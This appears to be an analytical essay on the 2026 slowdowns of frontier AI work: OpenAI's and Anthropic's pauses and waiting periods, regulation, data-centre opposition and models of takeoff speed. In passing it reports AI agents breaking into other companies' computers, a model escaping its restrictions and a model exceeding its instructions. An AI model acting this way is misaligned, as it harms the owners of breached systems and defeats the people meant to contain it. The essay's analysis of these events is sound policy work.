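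On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce it. None of those measures limits how fast a company may train its models, so the accord is better evidence that the companies agree on outside checks than that they agree to slow down. Amodei welcomed it for supporting steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

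### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's delay to its next model first became public in the share prospectus the company filed on 26 October. Anthropic wrote that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect it better against theft. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, notes that the statement appears among the risk factors, where Anthropic also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

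In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei wrote that the delay would last at least six weeks. He said it was "not due to any safety or security incidents", or to a credible concern that one had occurred. Anthropic used the time to improve the new model's alignment and secure its weights. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That number doesn't indicate how serious the problems were. Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

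Anthropic also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. When it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", staff must wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable, but they can use it immediately for alignment, security and other safety research. This waiting period is the most unusual of Anthropic's measures because it applies directly to recursive self-improvement. It gives staff time to study the model before it influences its successors.

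During the wait, capabilities research can continue with help from earlier, slightly weaker models. Anthropic also decides which work is exempt, and the boundary is unclear in places. For example, a method for finding errors in a model's reasoning might make the model both safer and better at mathematics. A company that wanted to get around the rule could describe much useful research as safety work.

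Amodei calls the wait an experiment and wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer, so Anthropic's own wait is between about a sixth and a quarter as long as the one he recommends. Global News takes the gap as a sign of pressure from investors. A company acting alone also has reason to choose a shorter wait, since its rivals don't have to wait at all. Anthropic says it may extend the wait. If it does so only after a law binds its competitors, fear of falling behind will look like a better explanation for the gap than pressure from investors.

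Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a statement on the same day, ChatGPT's fourth anniversary. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), they proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and these limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before their models passed each capability threshold. The test for the first threshold would focus on whether people could still monitor the models. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

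OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. It promised to publish its progress on this measure, although competitors would like to know it. Under the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, such information could make the race more dangerous. But publication would also let outsiders notice rapid progress before a release. This depends on OpenAI promptly publishing figures for its internal models, measured on a consistent test.

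Twelve days earlier, Altman had been asked whether Anthropic's approach was safe. He said he didn't know, and that Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. Two companies that both want to slow down might keep going because neither can see the other's precautions. Evaluators working inside both companies could reduce this problem without revealing how capable each company's next model is.

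### Models released in October and November

Developers kept releasing models throughout the debate. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so its pause on general releases must have begun after then or covered only newer models. In early November, The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had continued to release advanced models despite calling for a slowdown.

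Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's announcement. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

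The releases don't prove that the pauses were fake. A model that a company sells in November may have finished most of its training in the summer, so a delay in pretraining affects products many months later. Customers in November 2026 would therefore see almost no difference between a real pause in pretraining and a fictional one. The prospectus is useful evidence of a delay, because Anthropic could face legal trouble for misleading investors about one. Even *Same Song, New Ticker*, which expresses distrust of the company, accepts for this reason that it postponed something. But only Anthropic knows what it had planned to start in November.

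### Alarm inside the companies

If the companies acted on what they learned about their models, restraint should begin soon after a discovery, cover the kind of work that went wrong, and end after repairs. OpenAI's actions fit this pattern well. It stopped risky internal work right after the July incident, and it paused on 20 September, the day a model escaped its restrictions. It resumed after its agents had searched for weaknesses and engineers had repaired them. According to TheWrap, Brockman said that OpenAI had also moved 25% of its production engineers to security work around August, which is more than a company would have needed to do if it wanted only good publicity.

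Anthropic's November delay fits the pattern less well because the company says no incident prompted it. But Amodei believed that automated research was speeding up, and in November METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A company can reasonably take precautions before anything goes wrong, but outsiders then have no event to check its explanation against.

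Visibility also affected what the companies knew. Amodei asked every frontier developer to act as though the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, which he could do only because OpenAI's failure was public. Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins on 30 July, ten days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents, although the earliest break-in dated from April, according to Anadolu Agency. OpenAI's incident may well have prompted Anthropic to search its old test runs. A public incident can therefore lead other developers to change their work even if no customer or politician complains.

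OpenAI halted the training of its best models after the September incident, even though the incident apparently did little damage. The company may have seen the escape as evidence that its defences didn't work, or it may have feared what another break-in would do to its reputation so soon after July. Both explanations are likely, and they are hard to separate because either would have led to the same pause. Internal messages from 20 September could show whether the company was more worried about its defences or its reputation.

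### Pressure from staff, the public and the law

The employees' letter is weak evidence that staff pressure caused the pauses. It came too late to explain OpenAI's first restrictions on its research systems, though it could have contributed to the August pause, whose exact starting date OpenAI did not give. It also asked the government to make a slowdown possible, whereas the companies halted particular projects. The letter seems to have had more influence on the public debate than on the pauses. Amodei used its title for his essay six weeks later and linked to it, and "pacing" became the usual word for a slowdown.

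Staff could have exerted more pressure in private, by threatening to leave or refusing to work on a training run. Amodei believes that recruits already influence companies by choosing between them on safety grounds. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, cautions that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise its responsible practices because they expect the company to like it, and rivals may then overestimate how much recruits care. The same could be true of an open letter once a company's leaders have endorsed it.

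OpenAI disclosed its August pause after it ended, and Anthropic first mentioned its pretraining delay in a prospectus. If public anger had caused the pauses, the companies should have restrained the products that people complained about and announced it quickly. The September polls found majorities for slower development, but Pew had found similar unease in February, when neither company had announced a training pause. Because public opinion barely changed, it can't by itself explain why the companies acted when they did, though it could have made them more sensitive to incidents.

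Public reaction probably mattered more for GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers would have seen if the model exceeded its instructions, and some would have posted the results. Under the release rule, OpenAI had a clear reason to wait, since a specific fault was likely to become public and more testing might fix it. Concern for customers' safety would have led to the same decision.

Fear of existing law fits the pauses at OpenAI better than fear of new law does. Breaking into another company's computers can already lead to lawsuits or prosecution. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had failed to contain its experimental systems. OpenAI disputes this. The company could have foreseen such a case in July, but fear of one would be a response to legal pressure, which would exist even if the public hardly cared about AI.

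Companies hoping to avoid new laws would probably make voluntary promises and argue that these were enough. The White House accord fits that prediction, as does OpenAI's position in the summer, when it opposed direct regulation of models and suggested that independent industry bodies check them instead. By mid-September, however, Altman was welcoming federal safety rules. Amodei's November proposals are even harder to explain if his company only wanted to avoid regulation. He asked for binding limits on self-improvement, and he wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even when they complied with the rules.

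The November elections strengthened politicians who wanted restrictions. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that calls for new rules were growing. Amodei may have timed his detailed proposals to influence the next Congress. Anthropic had disclosed the delay to pretraining in October, before the elections, so they can't explain it.

### Share sales and rivals

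Anthropic released two models ten days before its stock market debut on 19 November, and Amodei published his essay eleven days after the debut. This timing matches what a company might do if it wanted to release its best products before selling shares and talk about responsibility once the money was safe. Such a company might also keep bad news quiet, but Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in its prospectus. A company concerned only with its share price would have preferred not to delay the model at all, unless it thought a theft or an accident would cost shareholders more.

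The rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of the essay doesn't settle the question. The index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at the close that day, so funds tracking them had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay. The listing explanation also fits OpenAI poorly. OpenAI paused training twice without having shares to sell to the public, and it ruled out a listing in 2026, citing safety.

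The pauses don't look like attempts to gain a competitive advantage, since OpenAI and Anthropic stopped their own work while Google was free to continue. Companies seeking an advantage should prefer restraint that hurts their rivals much more than themselves. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI also said its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Neither company published an estimate of what it lost. Security work may also have protected their commercial position, because a competitor that stole a model's weights would gain months of work.

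Google provides a rough comparison. Some of its employees signed the same letter, it operated under the same American politicians, and its models had also broken into other companies. Yet its most visible response that autumn was to release a series of new models, so industry-wide pressure alone can't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic announced training pauses. OpenAI had suffered the most public failure, and Anthropic had built its reputation and much of its recruitment on caution, so the same events may have affected them more. However, Google could have paused some training without announcing it, which weakens the comparison.

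The timing of OpenAI's pauses suggests that they were mainly a response to what the company had just learned, though legal risk and fear of another public failure likely contributed. Anthropic's later measures depended more on its leaders' expectations about automated research and their belief that the company was in a position to wait. Social pressure probably made both companies more cautious, but no pause in the public record clearly depended on it.

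### The charge that a slowdown serves incumbents

Critics of the proposed rules were more interested in who would benefit if everyone else had to pause than in why the companies had paused. In August, David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued in response to the November essay that established companies would write the rules and keep newcomers out. He also thought Amodei had said too little about who would control regulators with the power to stop AI development.

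The charge has some support from within the industry. Altman said people might, consciously or not, use real risks to argue for leaving AI in the hands of a few companies. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI's Dean Ball said such models could undermine the leading laboratories' business, according to Inc. Russia. Anthropic supports tighter limits on advanced chip sales to China. Amodei openly defends the limits as a way to stop authoritarian governments from building powerful AI first, but they would also weaken some of Anthropic's competitors.

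Amodei replied in August that regulation could entrench companies or restrain them, depending on what it contained. According to Fortune (2026), he said Anthropic tried "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". Rules that apply only to frontier developers would spare a small business that builds an app on someone else's model. But they might still discourage a new company from training its own frontier model, because it would have to pay for auditors, monitoring and security before it had much revenue.

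The effect of a compulsory waiting period depends on which models it covers. Suppose one developer is three months ahead and Congress requires a 90-day wait after powerful new models. If the rule covers all developers' models, the leader stays about three months ahead and has less reason to fear that a rival will use automated research to overtake it. If it covers only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own rule does, a rival can match the leader's model without triggering the wait and could use the leader's 90 days to close much of the gap. The narrower rule would therefore be harder to defend as a safety measure against fast followers, but also less useful to an incumbent.

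The voluntary pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the charge, that the companies want to slow only their competitors. They don't rule out the weaker version, because a company can accept a modest setback now in the hope of a law that protects its position later. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks Anthropic's safety practices are far from adequate and that its attempt to lead the industry encourages others to race. He still supports its opposition to a federal law that would stop states from regulating frontier AI. A rule can benefit Anthropic and still reduce a real danger, so lawmakers would have to judge it by what it requires and who can check that companies comply.

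## Investment, competition and opposition to data centres

Many accounts of the AI race, which OpenAI and Anthropic tried to slow in 2026, begin with the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. If they are right, the public release of one product sped up AI development more than any public outcry has since slowed it. Documents from the time support part of this story, but some of its best-known details are estimates or hearsay.

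### How Google responded to ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT launched, fear of a public reaction had kept Google from widely releasing its own conversational model, LaMDA. Google had shown LaMDA in May 2021, and from August 2022 it let a limited number of people try a version. Two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, employees asked at a staff meeting whether Google had missed its chance. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, replied that wrong answers would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's, so it had to move more cautiously, according to CNBC.

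Google's fear of falling behind soon outweighed it. The New York Times reported in December, citing a memo and a recording, that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had redirected the work of several groups, and that staff from research and trust and safety were moving to new AI products. In January 2023 the newspaper described an internal presentation with plans for more than twenty products that year. Google would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take and use a fast track called the "Green Lane" to push ethics reviewers to approve AI products sooner. In terms of the release rule, ChatGPT had made waiting riskier for Google, so the company accepted a larger chance of public harm.

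Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, a day before Microsoft presented the new Bing. Bard made a mistake about a space telescope in a Google advertisement, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public six weeks later. Bloomberg reported that a manager had overruled reviewers who thought Bard wasn't ready. The manager said she had passed their concerns to senior leaders, who chose a limited launch. In April Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and Pichai said this would speed up progress.

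Other parts of the story have been exaggerated. The Times wrote that Google's management had declared a "code red", but Pichai later said he hadn't issued one himself. The claim that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months is an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS, based on web traffic. The Wall Street Journal reported talks about new Microsoft funding for OpenAI in October 2022, before ChatGPT launched, although people describe the multibillion-dollar investment announced in January 2023 as a response to ChatGPT's success. Microsoft's search engineers later wrote that OpenAI had shown them its next model in the summer of 2022. That model impressed Microsoft before the public had seen it.

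Other companies followed quickly. Meta had taken down Galactica, a model for scientific writing, in November 2022 after three days of criticism. In February 2023 it released a new language model, LLaMA, to researchers and set up a group for generative AI products. The Chinese search company Baidu presented a chatbot in March. Google's chatbot, Bard, ran on a version of LaMDA, which was nearly two years old, so ChatGPT first affected when Google released a model. Any effect on how fast companies built better models came later, through investment, and is harder to measure.

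### DeepSeek's cheap model

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's best public model for step-by-step reasoning, and let anyone download it. Specialists already knew the company was capable. A month earlier it had published another model, whose final training run it said cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier experiments. Investors reacted only on 27 January, after DeepSeek's free app reached the top of Apple's American download chart. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value that day. The week's delay suggests that the app's popularity moved the market more than the technical papers did.

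Sam Altman welcomed the competition and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. On 31 January OpenAI launched a reasoning model, o3-mini, and gave free users access to it. Altman had announced three days before R1 came out that o3-mini was about two weeks away, so the launch is weak evidence that OpenAI was responding to R1. A week later OpenAI began showing users more of o3-mini's reasoning, which is better evidence because R1 already showed its own.

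Investors had feared that cheap models would make expensive data centres unnecessary. Within two weeks of the crash, Alphabet announced plans to spend about $75 billion in 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, both far more than the year before. President Trump called DeepSeek's success a wake-up call for American industry. In April OpenAI revised its safety framework to allow itself to relax some safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without them. The race model would predict such a step when a rival appears close behind, although OpenAI didn't name DeepSeek as the reason.

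### Spending and what drives it

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta had capital spending of $151 billion in 2023 and $246 billion in 2024, according to the Financial Times. Mint put the 2025 total at over $400 billion. After the first-quarter results of 2026, the Financial Times put the four companies' planned spending for the year at about $725 billion, nearly five times the 2023 figure. Amazon and Alphabet raised their plans again in July. In October, Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) put the largest technology companies' expected spending on data centres and AI at more than $800 billion, though that figure may cover more companies.

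ChatGPT's fame can't explain all of the growth in spending. The four companies spent about as much in 2022 as in 2023, the first full year after the launch, although spending shifted towards data centres as Amazon cut back on warehouses and Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than tripled. The largest increases came in 2025 and 2026, when AI had many paying customers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all said that demand for their cloud computing exceeded what they could supply. An American tax change in 2025 also let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment at once. Some of the growth would probably have happened even if developers had sold AI quietly to businesses and no chatbot had become famous.

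Visible success and expected profit are hard to separate, because companies predict profit partly from a product's popularity. The apparent stall after GPT-5's launch in August 2025 provides a rough test. All four companies still signalled higher spending that October, so they seem to have trusted their own orders and research more than the public mood. But cloud orders can't explain Meta's spending, since it rents out little computing to other companies. Meta might instead be spending out of fear of being left behind by famous rivals.

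Dated board papers would be better evidence, because a researcher could check whether spending plans rose after a rival's public success that brought in no revenue, such as a medal-level score in a mathematics competition, or after an undisclosed jump in orders. Visibility probably matters most to investors without private access. Microsoft could try OpenAI's next model before investing, but most people who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 had to judge the company by its products, published accounts and reputation.

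### How many data centres opponents have stopped

This investment requires data centres, the part of AI that neighbours can see and vote on. Three organisations count the projects that local opponents have disrupted in the United States. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* includes projects that opponents only delayed. Data Center Watch belongs to the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, according to PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion*, and sells its detailed reports. Heatmap counts only cancellations that followed sustained opposition. Relae, a climate company, counts projects stopped because of opposition, and its results appear in Johnson (2026), *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*.

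| Source of the count | Period | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, blocked or delayed | All of 2025 | not given | about $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch, blocked or delayed | January–March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, blocked or delayed | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap, cancelled | January–September 2026 | not given | at least $260 billion |
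| Heatmap, cancelled | July–September 2026 | not given | about $130 billion |
| Relae, stopped | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion |

The second-quarter figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026), and the $64 billion from McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, apparently for the same sixteen projects that Relae counted. (Johnson's article gives only $271 million for all projects since 2024, which must be a slip, probably for billions.)

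Heatmap's count is the most useful measure of lost projects because it leaves out delays and draws on a continuous survey of officials, filings and local news. It may be too low, since only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment and the total omits some projects that state moratoriums in Texas and New York had stalled, as Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) also reported. But a cancellation that follows a protest may have another cause, such as a customer pulling out.

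The $260 billion is the value of plans that companies would have carried out over several years, while the $800 billion is what they expect to spend in one, so the two figures don't show that opponents have removed a third of the year's investment. A developer that loses in one county may also build the same centre in the next. The counts do show that local opposition often succeeds. Heatmap found that companies cancelled about half of the projects that met a backlash in 2026. By comparison, Chappidi and Singh could tie only about 4% of listed AI incidents and controversies to a system's abandonment.

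### Neighbours' complaints and fear of AI

Most local complaints are about the buildings themselves. Residents in Texas have objected to noise, light, water pollution and how close the sites are to their homes, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Officials in Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031 because the local water supply is limited, although nobody had proposed a data centre there. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists several other places that acted before any company applied, mostly to give officials time to write rules on land, water and electricity.

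Companies are already spending money to settle complaints about electricity. Meta agreed to pay for power in Louisiana on terms that the utility Entergy claims will save its other customers $20 billion over twenty years. Some companies build their own power plants to draw less from the grid, but these plants often burn gas near people's homes, and the fumes have started new disputes.

A quieter building would not satisfy someone who fears AI itself. National campaigners often combine objections to AI with complaints about noise and electricity bills, and a planning meeting gives people who dislike AI a rare chance to vote against part of it. The counts therefore can't show how much opposition would remain if data centres were silent and paid all their own bills. The motive matters less to the pace of AI at first, since a blocked site supplies no computing power whatever the reason. It matters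 later, when companies decide whether to offer a town cheaper electricity or look elsewhere.

### The Texas pause

Texas ordered the pause with the largest potential reach. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, called for an audit of every data centre trying to join the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), and suspended approval of their connections until the audit was complete. The order applied to "Batch Zero", the first group of large electricity users that ERCOT was reviewing together, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). The order did not shut working data centres or ban construction, and sites with their own power plants and no link to the grid did not need the approval.

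In a letter on 21 September, Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data-centre projects. The regulator kept clearing some construction permits until campaigners noticed, then suspended those too and closed its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. It resumed normal reviews on 16 November, more than three weeks before ERCOT planned to report its findings. The first permit after that apparently went to SpaceX for a $24 billion project, according to Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*.

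The August pause stopped less construction than the size of the connection queue suggests. *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) puts the queue at 474 gigawatts, more than five times the most power the Texas grid has ever delivered at once. The state's chief utility regulator had already said that much of this demand would never arrive. Companies can request connections at several sites and build at only one, so many of the paused projects would never have been built anyway. Abbott's directives covered the grid, household bills and water, but not what the data centres' customers were training.

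### The federal moratorium bill

The federal proposal deals with AI much more directly. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March. He justified it mainly with warnings from AI researchers and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out" and statements by Amodei and Altman, whose companies depend on data centres.

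The bill would cover sites that develop or run AI at scale, and other sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. Construction and upgrades could not "commence or proceed" until Congress passed laws that did several things:

- The government would have to approve AI products before release.
- Workers would have to share in the gains from AI.
- New data centres could not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, and local communities could reject them.
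- Builders would get no subsidies and would have to create union jobs.

The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, which would make it harder for developers to move their data centres abroad.

Congress has not come close to passing a moratorium on AI data centres. Most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea in March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on 24 June with nine co-sponsors. By the end of August, the Senate had only referred its version to a committee, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*.

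Support has grown among Democrats. Frank Pallone, their senior member on the main House committee handling the bill, backed a national moratorium in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). On 17 November, two weeks after the midterm elections, a group of current and incoming House Democrats urged Congress to pass the bill. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) quotes Chellie Pingree of Maine on energy prices, dirty air and strain on the grid, and Jim McGovern of Massachusetts accusing the White House of being "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI". The bill expires with the current Congress in January, so supporters will have to reintroduce it.

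### The midterms and the fall in share prices

In the elections of 3 November, Democrats took seven Senate seats, at least 39 House seats and five governorships from the Republicans, according to *Democrats' election win spooks AI investors, hammering stocks* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Abbott after promising to keep data-centre approvals on hold until the legislature passed stricter laws. Abbott had himself imposed a pause, so voters were not choosing between a supporter and an opponent of one. AI may have contributed to the Democrats' wins, but the same article attributes them to broad dissatisfaction with Trump, especially over the war in Iran and the cost of fuel. In September, Data Center Watch had found little evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently decides elections.

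Two days after the vote, on 5 November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.56%, its largest one-day fall in nineteen months. Nvidia dropped 9.3%, its competitor AMD 17.3% and the data-centre company CoreWeave 9.8%, according to NDTV. Commentators blamed the election. Melissa Brown of the investment software company SimCorp said investors seemed to recognise that some of the winners wanted to slow construction of AI infrastructure.

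That reading is plausible, but no study has tested it, and the timing fits it poorly. Investors knew on Wednesday that Democrats had won Congress, yet data-centre shares fell by only 2 to 4% in early trading, according to Hindustan Times' *AI, defense stocks slide as clean energy shares rally*. Even then, analysts doubted that new laws could seriously delay construction. AMD's much steeper fall suggests that investors were also reacting to something specific to the company. A proper test would compare companies that planned to build in Texas with similar companies that didn't, hour by hour after the results. Whatever caused the fall, AI developers could still raise money, and Anthropic completed its record share sale two weeks later.

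### Why curbs would bite later

The new Congress will have limited power to stop construction. Democrats would hold 56 Senate seats if they won all the undecided races, four short of the 60 usually needed to bring a bill to a vote and eleven short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Ritesh Malik, an investor, told NDTV he expects no sweeping AI laws before 2029, but does expect Congress to summon the heads of AI companies and examine their data centres.

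Praveen Agrawal, who runs the Indian arm of the bank OakNorth, told NDTV that capacity already under construction should keep new models coming on schedule through 2028. He thinks higher costs and slower approvals threaten projects planned for after that. Agrawal is not a data centre specialist, but events in Texas support his view. By September, Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at its Abilene campus, part of OpenAI's Stargate project. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the last two started operating around 1 November, while Abbott's pause on permits was still in force. Opponents mostly defeat projects at the proposal stage, and a site that a county rejected in 2026 might not have supplied computing power for two years or more.

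The argument has two weak points. First, the moratorium bill would stop half-built sites as well as new ones, so it would affect construction immediately if it ever became law. Second, developers plan ahead, and one that expects to be short of computing power in 2029 may start rationing it earlier or hurry to start building while it still can. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January, so any company with an application pending in Texas has a good reason to get its permit before then.

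## How far pressure could change a takeoff

People say that a six-week training pause, a rejected data centre and a withheld model all slow AI down, but these would affect a takeoff in different ways:

- A delay moves progress later. AI then improves at the old speed, and the time lost stays the same.
- A change in slope makes progress slower for as long as its cause lasts, so the gap keeps growing.
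- A change in who leads, or in how much outsiders see, may not alter the speed at all, but it affects who controls the most capable AI and who has time to react.

### The arithmetic of delay

METR tracks AI progress by *time horizon*, the time skilled people need for tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Suppose the longest time horizon of any model doubles every four months. The table shows the effect of temporarily stopping all progress. The figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

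| Delay | Doublings lost | Time horizon on a given date |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.12 | 8% shorter |
| Six weeks | 0.35 | 21% shorter |
| Four months | 1 | half as long |
| One year | 3 | one-eighth as long |

If AI would have managed 16-hour tasks on a certain date, a six-week delay means it can only manage tasks of just under 13 hours on that date. It still reaches 16 hours six weeks later, so the delay is useful only if somebody uses the extra time.

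A change in the rate of progress has a larger effect in the long run. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a simple model in which time horizons depend on computing power and algorithms, and researchers need computing power for the experiments that improve the algorithms. In this model, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of time horizons. Time horizons that doubled every four months would instead double every eight. After one year they would be about a third of what they would have been, and after two years an eighth. The model assumes that AI can't set off a takeoff by continually improving its own software without more chips. If it can, limits on computing power would slow progress less.

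The table also assumes that every leading developer stops. Suppose instead that one company is two months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six months while the rival carries on. The rival catches up after two months and then takes the lead, so the pause delays the frontier by two months rather than six. A pause by the second-place company might not delay the frontier at all. The leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a long pause by one of them would mostly change who leads.

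A late product delays AI research even less predictably. Suppose OpenAI had held ChatGPT back for three and a half months, until GPT-4 was ready. Google would probably have panicked later, and some investors would have arrived later. But OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, and the richest developers could have continued their research at close to full speed. If investors respond mainly to how capable the best visible product is, most of the delayed investment would have arrived as soon as GPT-4 appeared. If money and talent instead take a fixed time to enter a field after people notice it, more of the delay would have lasted. We can't assume in either case that transformative AI would have arrived three and a half months later.

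The same caution applies to Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model. Eli Lifland is a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI takeoff. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that six weeks without pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. Anthropic's other research continues, and the postponed training run can use whatever researchers learn in the meantime. At a four-month doubling time, a delay of two or three days makes the time horizon 1% to 2% shorter than it would otherwise have been, compared with 21% if all progress had stopped for six weeks.

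### A wait in every generation

Unlike a single pause, a waiting period recurs with each generation of models. Suppose developers need T days to produce a generation, and a rule makes them wait w days before starting on the next. Each generation then takes T + w days, so the pace falls to T/(T + w) of what it was. The table shows the result for Anthropic's 14-day wait and for the two ends of the range that Amodei wants Congress to require.

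| Days per generation | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 14 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The wait becomes more restrictive as research speeds up. Some of Anthropic's models may already be less than three months apart. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. If each counts as a generation, which is doubtful, the company was producing one every month or two.

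The formula exaggerates the effect because it assumes that capabilities research stops during the wait. Researchers can continue with the previous model. If the new model would make research 25% faster, they get as much done in 14 days with the old model as they would in about 11 with the new one, so the wait delays research by less than three days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the delay is seven days. A waiting period therefore has the most effect when each model is much better at research than the last, which is also when a takeoff is most dangerous.

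Lifland's simulations, which account for continued research, suggest that a 14-day wait throughout a takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. These figures are medians of wide ranges. Lifland also assumes, generously, that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid the wait by making many small upgrades. However, the proposal would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially.

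Lifland would rather limit the computing power companies may use for AI research. Such a cap slows both experiments and the AI systems that help run them, and a developer can't get around it by using a slightly older AI model. In simulations with the AI Futures Project's model, a tenfold cut in a developer's research computing made the rest of a takeoff about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. That estimate depends partly on AI researchers' guesses about how much their progress relies on experiments. Even so, the estimated effect is far larger than any of the voluntary measures of 2026 would have.

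### Does the research loop sustain itself?

These estimates depend on whether recursive self-improvement outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If it does, the generations get shorter and a fixed wait takes up a growing share of each one. Otherwise, the generations get longer and the wait matters less.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, argued in September 2026 that the loop is too weak to sustain itself. He estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger. According to Noahpinion's summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he pointed out that OpenAI's AI could automate only short pieces of research and that progress needed exponentially more money and computing power. He also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating.

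METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, casts doubt on that last point. METR estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The increase surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

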